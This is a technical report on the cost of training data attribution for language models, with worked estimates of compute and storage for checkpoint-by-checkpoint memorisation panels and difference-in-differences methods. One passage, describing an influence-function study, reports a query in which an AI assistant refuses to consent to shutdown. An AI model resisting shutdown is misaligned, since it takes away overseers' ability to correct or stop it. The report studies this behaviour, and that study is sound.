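# The cost of training data attribution for large language models: measuring each example across many checkpoints

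## What training data attribution estimates, and from what measurements

Training data attribution estimates how particular training examples changed a model's behaviour. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that scores every training example by its importance to one output of the model. For a language model, a training example is usually a document or a fixed-length stretch of text. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, explain individual predictions, and decide which text the next model should train on.

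Training data attribution estimates the causal effect of training text on a model. A web page can support what a model wrote without having affected the model, so *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) separates corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which looks for the text that shaped the model. Training data attribution is contributive, and the text it finds need not state the fact in question.

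### Losses, training steps and checkpoints

Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. The loss is the negative of the log-likelihood, usually averaged over the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.5 to about 61%.

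Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, of which a large model has billions. The training program shuffles the examples and divides them into batches. In each training step, it computes the loss on one batch and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that loss. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and large language models are often trained for only one. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one point in training. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used Pythia, a family of eight openly published language models. Each was trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, with public checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so the model processes about a million sequences between checkpoints.

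Each training step moves the parameters in a direction averaged over the examples in the batch. A per-example gradient is one example's contribution to that average. It has one number per parameter, and together these give the size and direction of the change that the example would make on its own. One such gradient can have billions of entries, according to *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for attribution. Ordinary training adds the gradients together without keeping them separate.

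### The half of the comparison that nobody observes

What would the model have done had an example not been in training? Lesci and colleagues write the answer, for an example *x* and a checkpoint *c*, as a difference:

effect of *x* at *c* = (performance on *x* at *c*, after training with *x*) − (performance on *x* at *c*, without training on *x*)

Performance here is the log-likelihood, though accuracy would also work. Anyone with the checkpoint can measure the first term by running *x* through the model, but the second term can't be measured because the model that skipped *x* does not exist.

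Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's influence by training another model without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, call it the simplest and oldest measure of influence. It needs one extra model for every example, and its results are noisy because two training runs on identical data produce different models when the starting parameters or the order of the data differ. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that getting usable results for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. They instead trained models on random subsets, so that each model gave evidence about every example.

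Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For every document, they compared the average accuracy of the models that had trained on it with that of the models that had not. *TRAP* (2026), a work on privacy, uses only one pair of models, which gives the right answer on average but little evidence about an individual document. Zhang and colleagues judged the signal from two runs differing in one example too weak to use.

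Lesci and colleagues point out that averaging over many runs estimates how an example tends to affect models of a given architecture, but not how it affected one particular model. Someone who wants to know why a deployed model wrote a certain sentence is asking about that particular model.

Matlin and colleagues distinguish three changes to the training data, each with its own effect on a metric *f* of the trained parameters θ. The effect of removing a document *z* is f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where θ₋z are the parameters of a model trained without *z*. The effect of reweighting *z* is the derivative of *f* with respect to the document's weight. The effect of replacing the whole data mixture is the difference in *f* between models trained on the two mixtures. An estimate of one of these effects cannot be used as an estimate of another.

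Duplicated examples can score very differently depending on how influence is defined. If the training set holds two copies of a page, deleting one may change almost nothing, in which case leave-one-out scores both near zero even if the text matters a great deal. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a drawback of leave-one-out and instead defines influence by how much the loss on the output of interest fell each time training used the example. Both copies can then get credit.

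### Why one final loss is not enough

Suppose three texts all go into training between checkpoint 2 and checkpoint 3. The losses per token below are invented.

| Text | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard software licence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minutes of a village council | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A page of worked sums | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

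At checkpoint 4, the texts are indistinguishable by loss. In the earlier readings, the loss on the licence was always low, and training on it changed nothing. The loss on the council minutes stayed high until the model trained on them, then dropped by 2.6. Readings taken shortly before and after the training step are enough to distinguish the licence from the minutes.

The loss on the sums fell by 0.8 over the interval in which the model trained on them, but it had already fallen by 1.0 over the previous interval, before the model had seen the page. The model was presumably learning arithmetic from other pages. The raw drop therefore overstates this page's effect, and a fair estimate has to subtract the improvement that would have happened without it. Difference-in-differences, a technique from econometrics, estimates that improvement from text held out of training.

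A table of this kind, with a row for each example and a column for each checkpoint, is called a performance panel. The term also comes from econometrics.

Real data contain many texts like the licence. Zhang and colleagues call an example "simple" if models score well on it whether or not they trained on it. They found that simple examples tend to have low memorisation scores. For instance, templated notices about new stock options scored around 0.04, compared with 0.65 for an old news bulletin in capitals. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without having trained on that string.

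Ghosh and colleagues also tested how misleading a low loss can be. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked its loss on a frequent, a moderately frequent and a rare string after each epoch. For each string, they also tracked the loss of a comparison model trained without it. By a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the rare one last, at epoch 12. Measured against the comparison model, the order reversed, because training on the other strings was enough to learn most of what was needed to predict the frequent one. A fixed loss threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much a model learned from a given example, although the size of the effect may not transfer from an artificial grammar to web text.

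The comparison model's loss on a string outside its training data first falls, as the model learns the language, and later rises, as it overfits the strings it does see. The baseline for memorisation can be either the lowest point of that curve or its value at the same epoch. Memorisation starts no earlier, and often later, with the lowest point than with the same-epoch value.

### Memorisation and influence on a query

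The invented table covers only the model's predictions of its training examples. An example's effect on the model's prediction of that same example is called memorisation. Attribution more often starts from a query, which is an output or test text whose origin in the training data someone wants to find.

One query in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage found was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The scene shares little wording with the query, so a search for matching text would probably have missed it. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared only short phrases with the query, such as "continue existing".

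Feldman and Zhang use one formula for both influence and memorisation, defining memorisation as an example's influence on itself. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to compute how much each of 1,500 question-and-answer records influenced itself and every other record. Records with near-duplicates that differed by one token had an average self-influence of 0.50, against 1.41 for unique records, because the near-copies shared the effect. Yet the model reproduced the answers in these records far more closely, with a text-overlap score of 0.36 against 0.07. A low memorisation score therefore does not mean that a model cannot recite a text.

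A high memorisation score does not mean that a document affected the model's behaviour on other text. Zhang and colleagues found that documents with a large influence on unseen text generally had high memorisation scores, but that this influence dropped off among the most heavily memorised documents. They suspect that many of these were low-quality text that the model could only memorise.

A performance panel of training examples bears on memorisation. To study a query, one could add it as an extra row and watch its loss, but each step uses a whole batch. If the query's loss falls by 0.1 during a step on 1,024 sequences, that number contains nothing by which to divide the credit among them. Per-example gradients do allow a division. For a small step of plain gradient descent, Pruthi and colleagues approximate one example's share of the fall as

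(learning rate ÷ batch size) × (gradient of the query · gradient of the example)

The learning rate sets the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The share is positive when training on the example and training on the query would change the parameters in similar directions, and negative when the changes would be in opposing directions.

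### What the methods store

Attribution methods work from records of very different sizes. Performance is one number for each example at each checkpoint. A gradient has one number per model parameter for each example at each checkpoint, unless a random projection compresses it. The projection multiplies the gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving dot products. A saved checkpoint also has one number per parameter, but its size does not depend on the number of examples. Anyone who keeps the checkpoints can compute losses and gradients later, but must run the examples through the model again.

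Some methods need performance across checkpoints, some need gradients across checkpoints, and some need only the final model. Five approaches to the cost have emerged:

- Researchers can measure performance for a sample of examples at many checkpoints and estimate average effects for groups of them.
- They can save a limited number of checkpoints and compare the gradients of training examples with the gradient of the query at each, as the TracIn method of Pruthi and colleagues does.
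- They can take gradients from the final model alone, usually compressed, and in the case of influence functions combine them with the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example.
- They can record influence while the model trains, as In-Run Data Shapley does, which requires a decision to do so before training starts.
- They can retrain the model on many subsets of the data and fit scores to the outcomes, or differentiate the final result through the steps of a training run.

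Only the sampling approach relies on a performance panel as such.

### The linear datamodeling score

Checking an attribution method also requires retraining, because nobody observes the counterfactual. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. The evaluator draws equal-sized random subsets of the training set, trains a model on each, and records the outcome for a query, such as its loss. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the influence scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes across the subsets, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means that the method ordered the subsets correctly for every query, and 0 means no correlation on average. The score depends only on the order of the predictions, not their magnitude, so multiplying all the influence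 scores by ten would leave it unchanged.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the score as standard practice, but says it takes too much computation to use beyond small models. The paper also shows that randomness in retraining pushes the score towards zero. For a small image classifier, the variance from retraining was typically 3.4 times the variance from changing the data. By the paper's formula, even a flawless method would score below 0.8 on that classifier with five training runs per subset, so a middling score can be due to retraining noise as much as to the method.

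Adding up the scores of individual examples to estimate a group's effect assumes that their effects are additive. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. If the training data contained two copies of a page, the exact leave-one-out score of each would be close to zero, and the sum of the two scores would miss the change from training on a subset without either copy.

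## What a complete record of performance would cost

A complete performance panel would hold a score for every training example at every checkpoint. The computation required depends on how much arithmetic a model does per token when it trains and when it processes text without training. The totals below are this report's own calculations from published counts of parameters, tokens and checkpoints.

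### Three checkpoints cost as much as a training run

A program scores a text with a forward pass, which runs the text through the model once and gives the loss. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two, one to compute the gradient passed back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient for the layer's own parameters. The backward pass therefore takes about 4 operations per parameter per token, which brings the total for training to about 6.

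With *N* parameters, *D* tokens of training text and *C* checkpoints:

cost of training ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

cost of the full panel ≈ *C* × 2 × *N* × *D*

cost of the panel ÷ cost of training ≈ *C* ÷ 3

A training-run equivalent is the compute used to train the model once. The full panel, which scores all the training text at *C* checkpoints, takes *C*/3 training-run equivalents, regardless of the size of the model or dataset. Scoring at 3 checkpoints therefore takes as much compute as training the model once, and scoring at 300 takes as much as training it 100 times, whether the model has 70 million parameters or 70 billion.

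The formula assumes one pass through the data. Training for several epochs takes 6 operations per parameter for each token in every epoch, but the panel still requires only one score per example per checkpoint, so with *E* epochs the ratio falls to *C*/(3*E*). The operation count also leaves out the part of attention whose computation grows with the length of the text. This hardly affects the ratio, because the backward pass there also takes about twice as much work as the forward pass.

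### The sums for Pythia

An outsider can build a panel only with the checkpoints, the training text and the order in which the model saw it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides all three for eight models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and one on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Every model has 154 public checkpoints, and a script reconstructs the contents of each training batch. None of the earlier model families in the paper's comparison had more than 30 checkpoints. However, Lesci and colleagues left the 2.8-billion-parameter model out of their results after finding a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and its data order.

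The largest model, Pythia-12B, trained for 143,000 steps on 1,024 sequences each, for a total of 146 million sequences, or 300 billion tokens at 2,048 tokens per sequence. Ten of the 154 checkpoints fall within the first 512 steps and one is the untrained model, which leaves 143 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps. Training took about 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion operations, or 2.2 × 10²². Scoring every sequence at 143 checkpoints would take about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as 48 training runs. Including the other 11 checkpoints would raise the figure to 51.

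The version without near-duplicates would take less compute to measure, because it has only 207 billion distinct tokens and the model goes through them about one and a half times. Its panel would take about as much compute as 33 training runs. Lesci and colleagues, who worked with this version, judged it infeasible to score every sequence and measured a sample instead.

Very little of that compute goes to measuring each sequence around the time the model trains on it. Scoring each sequence only at the checkpoints just before and just after its training step would take two forward passes per sequence, or two-thirds of the compute of one training run. The training program already computes a loss for each sequence before updating on it, because it needs the gradient, and could log that loss with almost no extra compute. The other 141 columns of the panel show how the loss was moving before the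 model saw the sequence and whether any effect lasted. Dropping every column more than one checkpoint before a sequence's training step would still leave about 24 training runs' worth of compute.

### Scores are small and gradients are enormous

The scores take up little space, despite the computation needed to produce them. The panel for Pythia-12B has 146 million rows and 143 columns, or 21 billion scores. At 4 bytes each, they take up 84 GB, which fits on a laptop.

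It may be worth recording the loss on each token instead of one score per sequence. Lesci and colleagues note that the Pythia data pack several documents into one sequence, so a score for the sequence blends them. With the loss on each token, a researcher could separate the documents later. At the same precision, this would take 2,048 times as much storage, which comes to 172 TB at 4 bytes per number or 86 TB at half precision (2 bytes). An ordinary data centre has enough disks for either. The checkpoints themselves take less space, at 24 GB each in half precision and 3.4 TB for all 143.

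The gradient for one example has one number per parameter, so it also takes 24 GB. Gradients for all 146 million sequences at a single checkpoint would fill about 3.5 exabytes (3.5 million TB), roughly 40 million times the size of the panel with one score per sequence. Gradients for all 143 checkpoints would fill around 500 exabytes.

Those gradients are easier to compute than to store. Each needs a forward and a backward pass, about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a full set at one checkpoint takes about as much compute as one training run. An organisation that could train the model once could probably compute that set but could not store it. This differs from performance scores, where the barrier is compute.

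Storing gradients exactly in a more compact form doesn't help much either. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives one sequence's gradient for a standard layer as the product of two matrices, one holding the layer's inputs and the other the error signals, each with one row per token. Storing the two matrices instead of their product loses no information. But for a 2,048-token sequence and one of Pythia-12B's 5,120-by-5,120 weight matrices, the two factors together have 21 million entries and the product has 26 million, so the saving is about a fifth. The saving is greater for shorter sequences and wider matrices, but nowhere near the factor of about a million needed to reduce exabytes to terabytes. Large savings require discarding information, as random projection does.

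Influence functions also require the curvature of the loss, which in full is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For Pythia-12B, this table would have 1.4 × 10²⁰ entries and take up about 290 exabytes at half precision, regardless of the number of training examples, so practical methods have to approximate it.

### Reading the gradients back for each query

If the gradients can't be stored, they can be recomputed for each query. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF to shrink stored gradients, compared the two options on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) with about 233,000 training examples. A method that stored only 2.1 GiB of curvature statistics and recomputed the training gradients took 20 hours to answer a batch of queries, while one that stored 575 GiB of compressed gradients took 211 seconds. Loading the gradients from disk took up 96% of that time, so a faster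 processor would barely have helped.

The same problem appeared with Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. One method stored 1,639 GiB of compressed gradients for its fine-tuning data, the comparatively small set of examples used to adapt a model after its main training. Answering 1,000 queries took 782 seconds, or about 2.25 GB per second. At this rate, one pass through the 3.5 exabytes of uncompressed gradients for Pythia-12B, enough for a single batch of queries, would take about 50 years, or 18 days if the gradients were spread over a thousand such systems. The 84 GB panel would take 37 seconds.

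One pass through the gradients can answer a whole batch of queries, so the computation per query depends heavily on how many queries arrive together. Investigating one strange output takes nearly all the computation of a full pass. Compression reduces that computation but not the work of first computing gradients over the training data, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can be substantial for models trained for only a few epochs. Their large-scale tests used fine-tuning data, so the reading times for a full pretraining corpus are extrapolations.

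### Keeping the optimiser state

The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, a common choice and the one used for Pythia, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the direction and size of each step. Reproducing a step exactly, or resuming training from a checkpoint with one document left out, therefore requires those averages as well as the parameters.

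*OOM* (2026), a work on training large models with limited GPU memory, puts the optimizer's two averages and a full-precision copy of the parameters at 12 bytes per parameter. For Pythia-12B, that is 144 GB per checkpoint, or 21 TB over 143 checkpoints. The half-precision parameters alone take 24 GB per checkpoint, or 3.4 TB in total. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing the averages at lower precision, which cuts them from 8 bytes per parameter to 4 or 2 and would reduce the 21 TB to about 14 or 10.

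These amounts are small compared with the gradients. But a developer has to save the optimiser state during training, because the only way to recover it later is to run the training again.

### The sums for Olmo 3 and Olmicro

Pythia is small by current standards, especially in its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on almost twenty times as much text, and released the data and all the intermediate checkpoints. In the main pretraining stage, the 7B model processed 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of 512 sequences, and the 32B model processed 5.5 trillion in batches of 1,024. Each sequence was 8,192 tokens long, so the 7B model trained for about 1.41 million steps and the 32B model for about 656,000.

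The calculations below cover only that stage and assume a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as with Pythia. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB, and an exabyte (EB) is 1,000 PB.

| | Pythia-12B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 146 million | 724 million | 671 million |
| Checkpoints | 143 | 1,414 | 656 |
| Compute for the full panel, in training runs | 48 | 471 | 219 |
| One score per sequence, 4 bytes each | 84 GB | 4.1 TB | 1.8 TB |
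| One score per token, 2 bytes each | 86 TB | 17 PB | 7.2 PB |
| All checkpoints, parameters only, 2 bytes each | 3.4 TB | 20 TB | 42 TB |
| All checkpoints with optimiser state, 12 bytes per parameter | 21 TB | 119 TB | 252 TB |
| All gradients at one checkpoint, 2 bytes per entry | 3.5 EB | 10 EB | 43 EB |

Relative to its own training run, the 7B model's panel takes more compute than the other model's. Its batches were half the size, so it trained for more than twice as many steps and, at a fixed interval, has more than twice as many checkpoints. A longer interval would reduce the compute needed. Measuring thirty checkpoints would take as much compute as ten training runs for either model, but the gaps between measurements would be much wider.

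Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B model trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, and they price an hour on one of their Nvidia H100 GPUs at $2. At that speed, one pretraining run takes about 780,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.6 million. The full panel would cost about $340 million and occupy 1,024 GPUs for 19 years. For the 7B model, which trained at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, the panel would cost about $200 million. Both panel estimates assume that scoring uses the hardware as efficiently as training does. Scoring each distinct document only once would cost a little less, because the Olmo 3 mix repeats its best-rated web pages, some of them about seven times.

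In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built Olmo 3, released five small open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes them as a return to Pythia's approach with a newer generation of models, and notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The five models have 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total, mostly 1,000 steps apart.

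If the checkpoints were split evenly, each Olmicro model would have 341, and its panel would take as much compute as 114 training runs. Ai2 says that pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so its panel would occupy that machine for under four months. The true figure is probably lower, because the smaller models trained on less text and so likely have fewer checkpoints than average. A university group could manage that. The 2.7-billion-parameter model takes about a week on 16 such machines, so its panel would need all 16 for about 114 weeks, which would be much harder to arrange.

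### Mixture-of-experts models

Pythia and Olmo 3 are dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts that uses 4 for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the smaller number active for each token.

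For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute for both training and scoring scales with the number of active parameters, so that number cancels as before and the panel still takes about as much compute as *C*/3 training runs. Storage for the scores does not change either. But the checkpoints and optimiser state have to include every expert. A hypothetical model with 12 billion active parameters and 120 billion in total, trained on the same text as Pythia-12B and with as many checkpoints, would need the same 10²⁴ operations to compute its panel and the same 84 GB to store it. Its checkpoints would take 34 TB instead of 3.4 TB, and its gradients at one checkpoint would take up to 35 exabytes instead of 3.5.

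The figure is an upper bound because an expert that no token in a sequence used has a gradient of zero for that sequence, and zeros need no storage. This saves little space on long sequences. If the router in the 128-expert layer spread its choices evenly, a sequence of 2,048 tokens would send 64 tokens to each expert, and nearly every expert would be used. Short sequences save more, since a text of ten tokens could use at most 40 of the 128 experts.

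Operation counts also predict running time less well for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active, with a dense model of 4 billion on a set of maths questions. Despite having fewer active parameters, the mixture-of-experts model used about 70 GB of memory against 17 GB and processed 4,618 tokens per second against 12,767. The slowdown should be smaller for scoring existing text than for writing answers, because the program can send many tokens through each expert at once. Tao and colleagues found that in their early tests training also slowed down as they added experts, although the useful work per token hardly changed. Among the overheads that grow with total size, they name gradient synchronisation and optimiser updates, neither of which is part of a scoring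 pass. A panel for a mixture-of-experts model could therefore take somewhat less time than *C*/3 training runs.

Researchers can already try measuring each example across many checkpoints with OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ran a fixed set of texts through 34 of its pretraining checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,200,000. OLMoE went through its pretraining text about 1.3 times, so running all of that text once through the same 34 checkpoints would take about as much compute as 9 training runs.

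## Measuring a sample and estimating effects for groups of examples

Lesci and colleagues note that a full panel can take a lot of compute and memory, so they estimate average effects for groups of examples that the model trained on at about the same time, rather than effects for individual examples. This requires scores for only a small sample of each group. It also avoids having to estimate the effect of one particular example, which is hard because examples differ in ways that nobody records.

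### Expected counterfactual memorisation

Expected counterfactual memorisation is the average memorisation, at checkpoint *c*, of the examples that a model trained on at step *g*.

A memorisation profile is a table of these averages, with a row for each group and a column for each checkpoint. Entries are zero for checkpoints before a group's training step, because the model had not yet seen the text. Lesci and colleagues call the entry at the training step itself instantaneous memorisation, any later entry persistent memorisation, and the entry at the final checkpoint residual memorisation. If the training program shuffled the data, each group is a random sample of the corpus, so its average also describes how training at that step would have affected other text from the same source.

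### The difference estimator and difference-in-differences

Performance on held-out text can stand in for how the model would have performed on the group without training on it, which can't be observed. The difference estimator subtracts the average performance on held-out text from the average performance on the group, both at checkpoint *c*. It is correct on average if both sets of text come from the same distribution and chance decided which texts went into training. This condition fails if, for example, a developer removes near-duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. Lesci and colleagues had reason to worry about this because they studied models trained on the deduplicated Pile but took their held-out text from the original Pile's validation set.

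The difference-in-differences estimator also uses the last checkpoint before the group's training step:

effect at *c* = (group at *c* − group before training) − (held-out at *c* − held-out before training)

Suppose a model trains on a group of examples between steps 40,000 and 41,000. The per-token log-likelihoods below are invented, and higher (less negative) is better.

| | Step 40,000 | Step 41,000 | Step 60,000 |
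|---|---|---|---|
| The group | −2.60 | −2.52 | −2.48 |
| Held-out text | −2.70 | −2.69 | −2.60 |

At step 41,000 the difference estimator gives −2.52 + 2.69 = 0.17. But the group was already 0.10 ahead at step 40,000, before the model had seen any of it, so it must be easier text. Difference-in-differences subtracts this initial gap. Between the two steps, the group improved by 0.08 and the held-out text by 0.01, which gives an effect of 0.07. By step 60,000 the group has improved by 0.12 since step 40,000 and the held-out text by 0.10, so the effect has shrunk to 0.02, even though the model predicts the group better than it did at step 41,000.

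The estimate requires two assumptions. Parallel trends means that, if the model had not trained on the group, its average performance on the group would have changed by as much as its performance on the held-out text. No anticipation means that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is safe to assume for a program that reads its batches in order. Parallel trends is weaker than the assumption behind the difference estimator, because the group can be easier or harder than the held-out text as long as the two would have improved at the same rate. It can still fail, for example if the group contained more computer code than the held-out text and the model was getting better at code especially quickly. The group might then have improved by 0.04 without any training on it. In that case, the true effect at step 41,000 would be 0.04, and the estimate of 0.07 would be nearly twice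 as large.

Lesci and colleagues use the version of the method that Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) developed in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* for groups treated at different times. Callaway and Sant'Anna also show how to test the parallel-trends assumption. If it holds in every period, the groups should have moved in parallel before treatment, and a performance panel with columns from before each group's training step can be used to check this. Callaway and Sant'Anna warn that opposite deviations can cancel out. If performance on code rose relative to held-out code while performance on web pages fell relative to held-out web pages, the overall average could look parallel even though neither group's trend was.

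### How many examples each estimator needs

Let *n* be the number of sampled sequences in a group, *m* the number of held-out sequences, and σ² the variance of performance from one sequence to another. Let ρ be the correlation between a sequence's performance at the earlier checkpoint and at the later one. Assuming σ² is the same throughout and ρ is the same for both sets of text, the formulas of Lesci and colleagues reduce to:

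variance of the difference estimator = σ²/*n* + σ²/*m*

variance of difference-in-differences = 2(1 − ρ) × (σ²/*n* + σ²/*m*)

Most of the variation in performance comes from how predictable the texts are. Legal boilerplate scores well at both checkpoints and a table of random numbers scores badly at both, so subtracting the earlier score removes much of the noise. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor 2(1 − ρ) is 0.2, so difference-in-differences needs only a fifth as many examples for the same precision. At 0.5 the two estimators are equally precise, and below 0.5 subtracting the earlier score adds more noise than it removes. Lesci and colleagues expect the correlation to exceed 0.5, because vocabulary and grammar affect a text's score in the same way before and after training. The correlation probably falls as the checkpoints get further apart, which would make estimates of long-term effects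 noisier than those of immediate effects.

The standard error of difference-in-differences is about 0.05σ with 100 sampled sequences per group, 2,000 held-out sequences and a correlation of 0.9. The difference estimator would need 500 sampled sequences per group and 10,000 held-out sequences to reach the same standard error.

### A panel of 16,300 sequences

Pythia's public checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated each run of 1,000 consecutive batches as one group, as if the model had trained on all 1,024,000 sequences at once. They drew 10 batches at random from each of the 143 groups and 10 sequences from each of those batches, which gave 14,300 training sequences. They also added 2,000 held-out sequences. Their main analysis covers the first pass through the data, with 95 groups and 96 checkpoints from step 0 to step 95,000. In the remaining steps, the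 model trained on documents it had already seen, packed into different sequences.

Scoring 16,300 sequences at 96 checkpoints takes 1.56 million forward passes. For Pythia-12B, this is about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.36% of the compute used to train the model. Scoring all 97 million sequences from the first 95,000 steps at the same checkpoints would take as much compute as 21 training runs, so sampling reduced the compute by a factor of about 6,000. The scores take up about 6 MB.

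Lesci and colleagues ran all their experiments on a server with a single Nvidia A100 GPU. At 40% of that GPU's rated speed, scoring the sample with every checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model would take about a week. Sampling examples does not reduce the number of checkpoints, so researchers would still have to save and load all 96, which take up 2.3 TB for this model.

The profile for the first pass has 4,560 entries on or after a group's training step. If a researcher tested each entry separately at the usual 5% level, about 228 would look significant by chance even if the model had memorised nothing. Lesci and colleagues instead compute confidence intervals that hold for all the entries together.

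### What the Pythia profiles contain

Every group had some instantaneous memorisation. It was stronger early in training than late and roughly followed the learning rate.

Persistent memorisation was stronger in larger models. The method detected none in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. On average, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model trained on the text. By step 95,000, many groups had no statistically significant effect left, while the groups the model had trained on most recently had the strongest effects. With 100 sequences per group, the method could have missed small effects.

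Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both patterns. Large updates early in training would make the model memorise new text strongly and forget older text, while the small updates near the end would do less of both. A single training run cannot test this explanation well, because the learning rate and the time left to forget shrink together. Lesci and colleagues advise developers to place text early in training if a model should learn from it but not memorise it. The original analysis of Pythia found no effect of position, and they attribute this disagreement to different measures and statistics.

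The estimates also depend on the performance measure. Most of the instantaneous memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared when log-likelihood was replaced with the share of tokens that the model ranked first. Training had raised the probability of the correct tokens, but seldom enough to make them the model's top prediction.

Different models also had similar profiles. The 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's well. The profiles of the two smallest models predicted it less well, possibly because their training was unstable. The comparison uses Pearson correlation, which ignores scale. A small model that memorised every group half as strongly as a large one would have a correlation of 1 with it, so the result is more about the pattern of memorisation across training than the amount.

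### Evidence from other models

Lesci and colleagues tested one family of models, trained on English text. Other researchers have found some of the same patterns elsewhere, one group before that study and others since. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) wanted to check whether a developer had trained a model on the data it claimed. Their method amounts to difference-in-differences with loss in place of log-likelihood. For each text, they subtracted its loss from the average loss on held-out text, then computed how much this gap grew from one checkpoint to the next.

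In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained for the study, the gap was largest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the text, and then declined. The pattern also appeared in a 10% sample of Pythia's data, more clearly at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. With a 1% sample of the training data, the tests used 1.3% as much compute as training the model.

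A randomised experiment does not need to assume parallel trends. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller sets of texts used fewer levels). The texts that appeared zero times were a fair comparison group, so the effect of inserting a text could be estimated from the simple difference between the inserted texts and this group. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus of 100 billion tokens and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

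Wei and colleagues also trained six models with the inserted texts included only in certain parts of training. The model given them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end. The model given them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model given them throughout. This result, from a different architecture and dataset, supports the advice to put sensitive text early in training. However, the experiment required training new models and measured effects only for the inserted texts.

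Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found the effect of recency without using intermediate checkpoints. They tested whether a model gives higher likelihood to text that came later in its training data, using more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most once in 100 million times. Scores for individual texts were noisy, and the trend was clear only over many texts. They could reduce the noise by subtracting an independent model's likelihood for each text, which removes much of the variation in how predictable the texts are.

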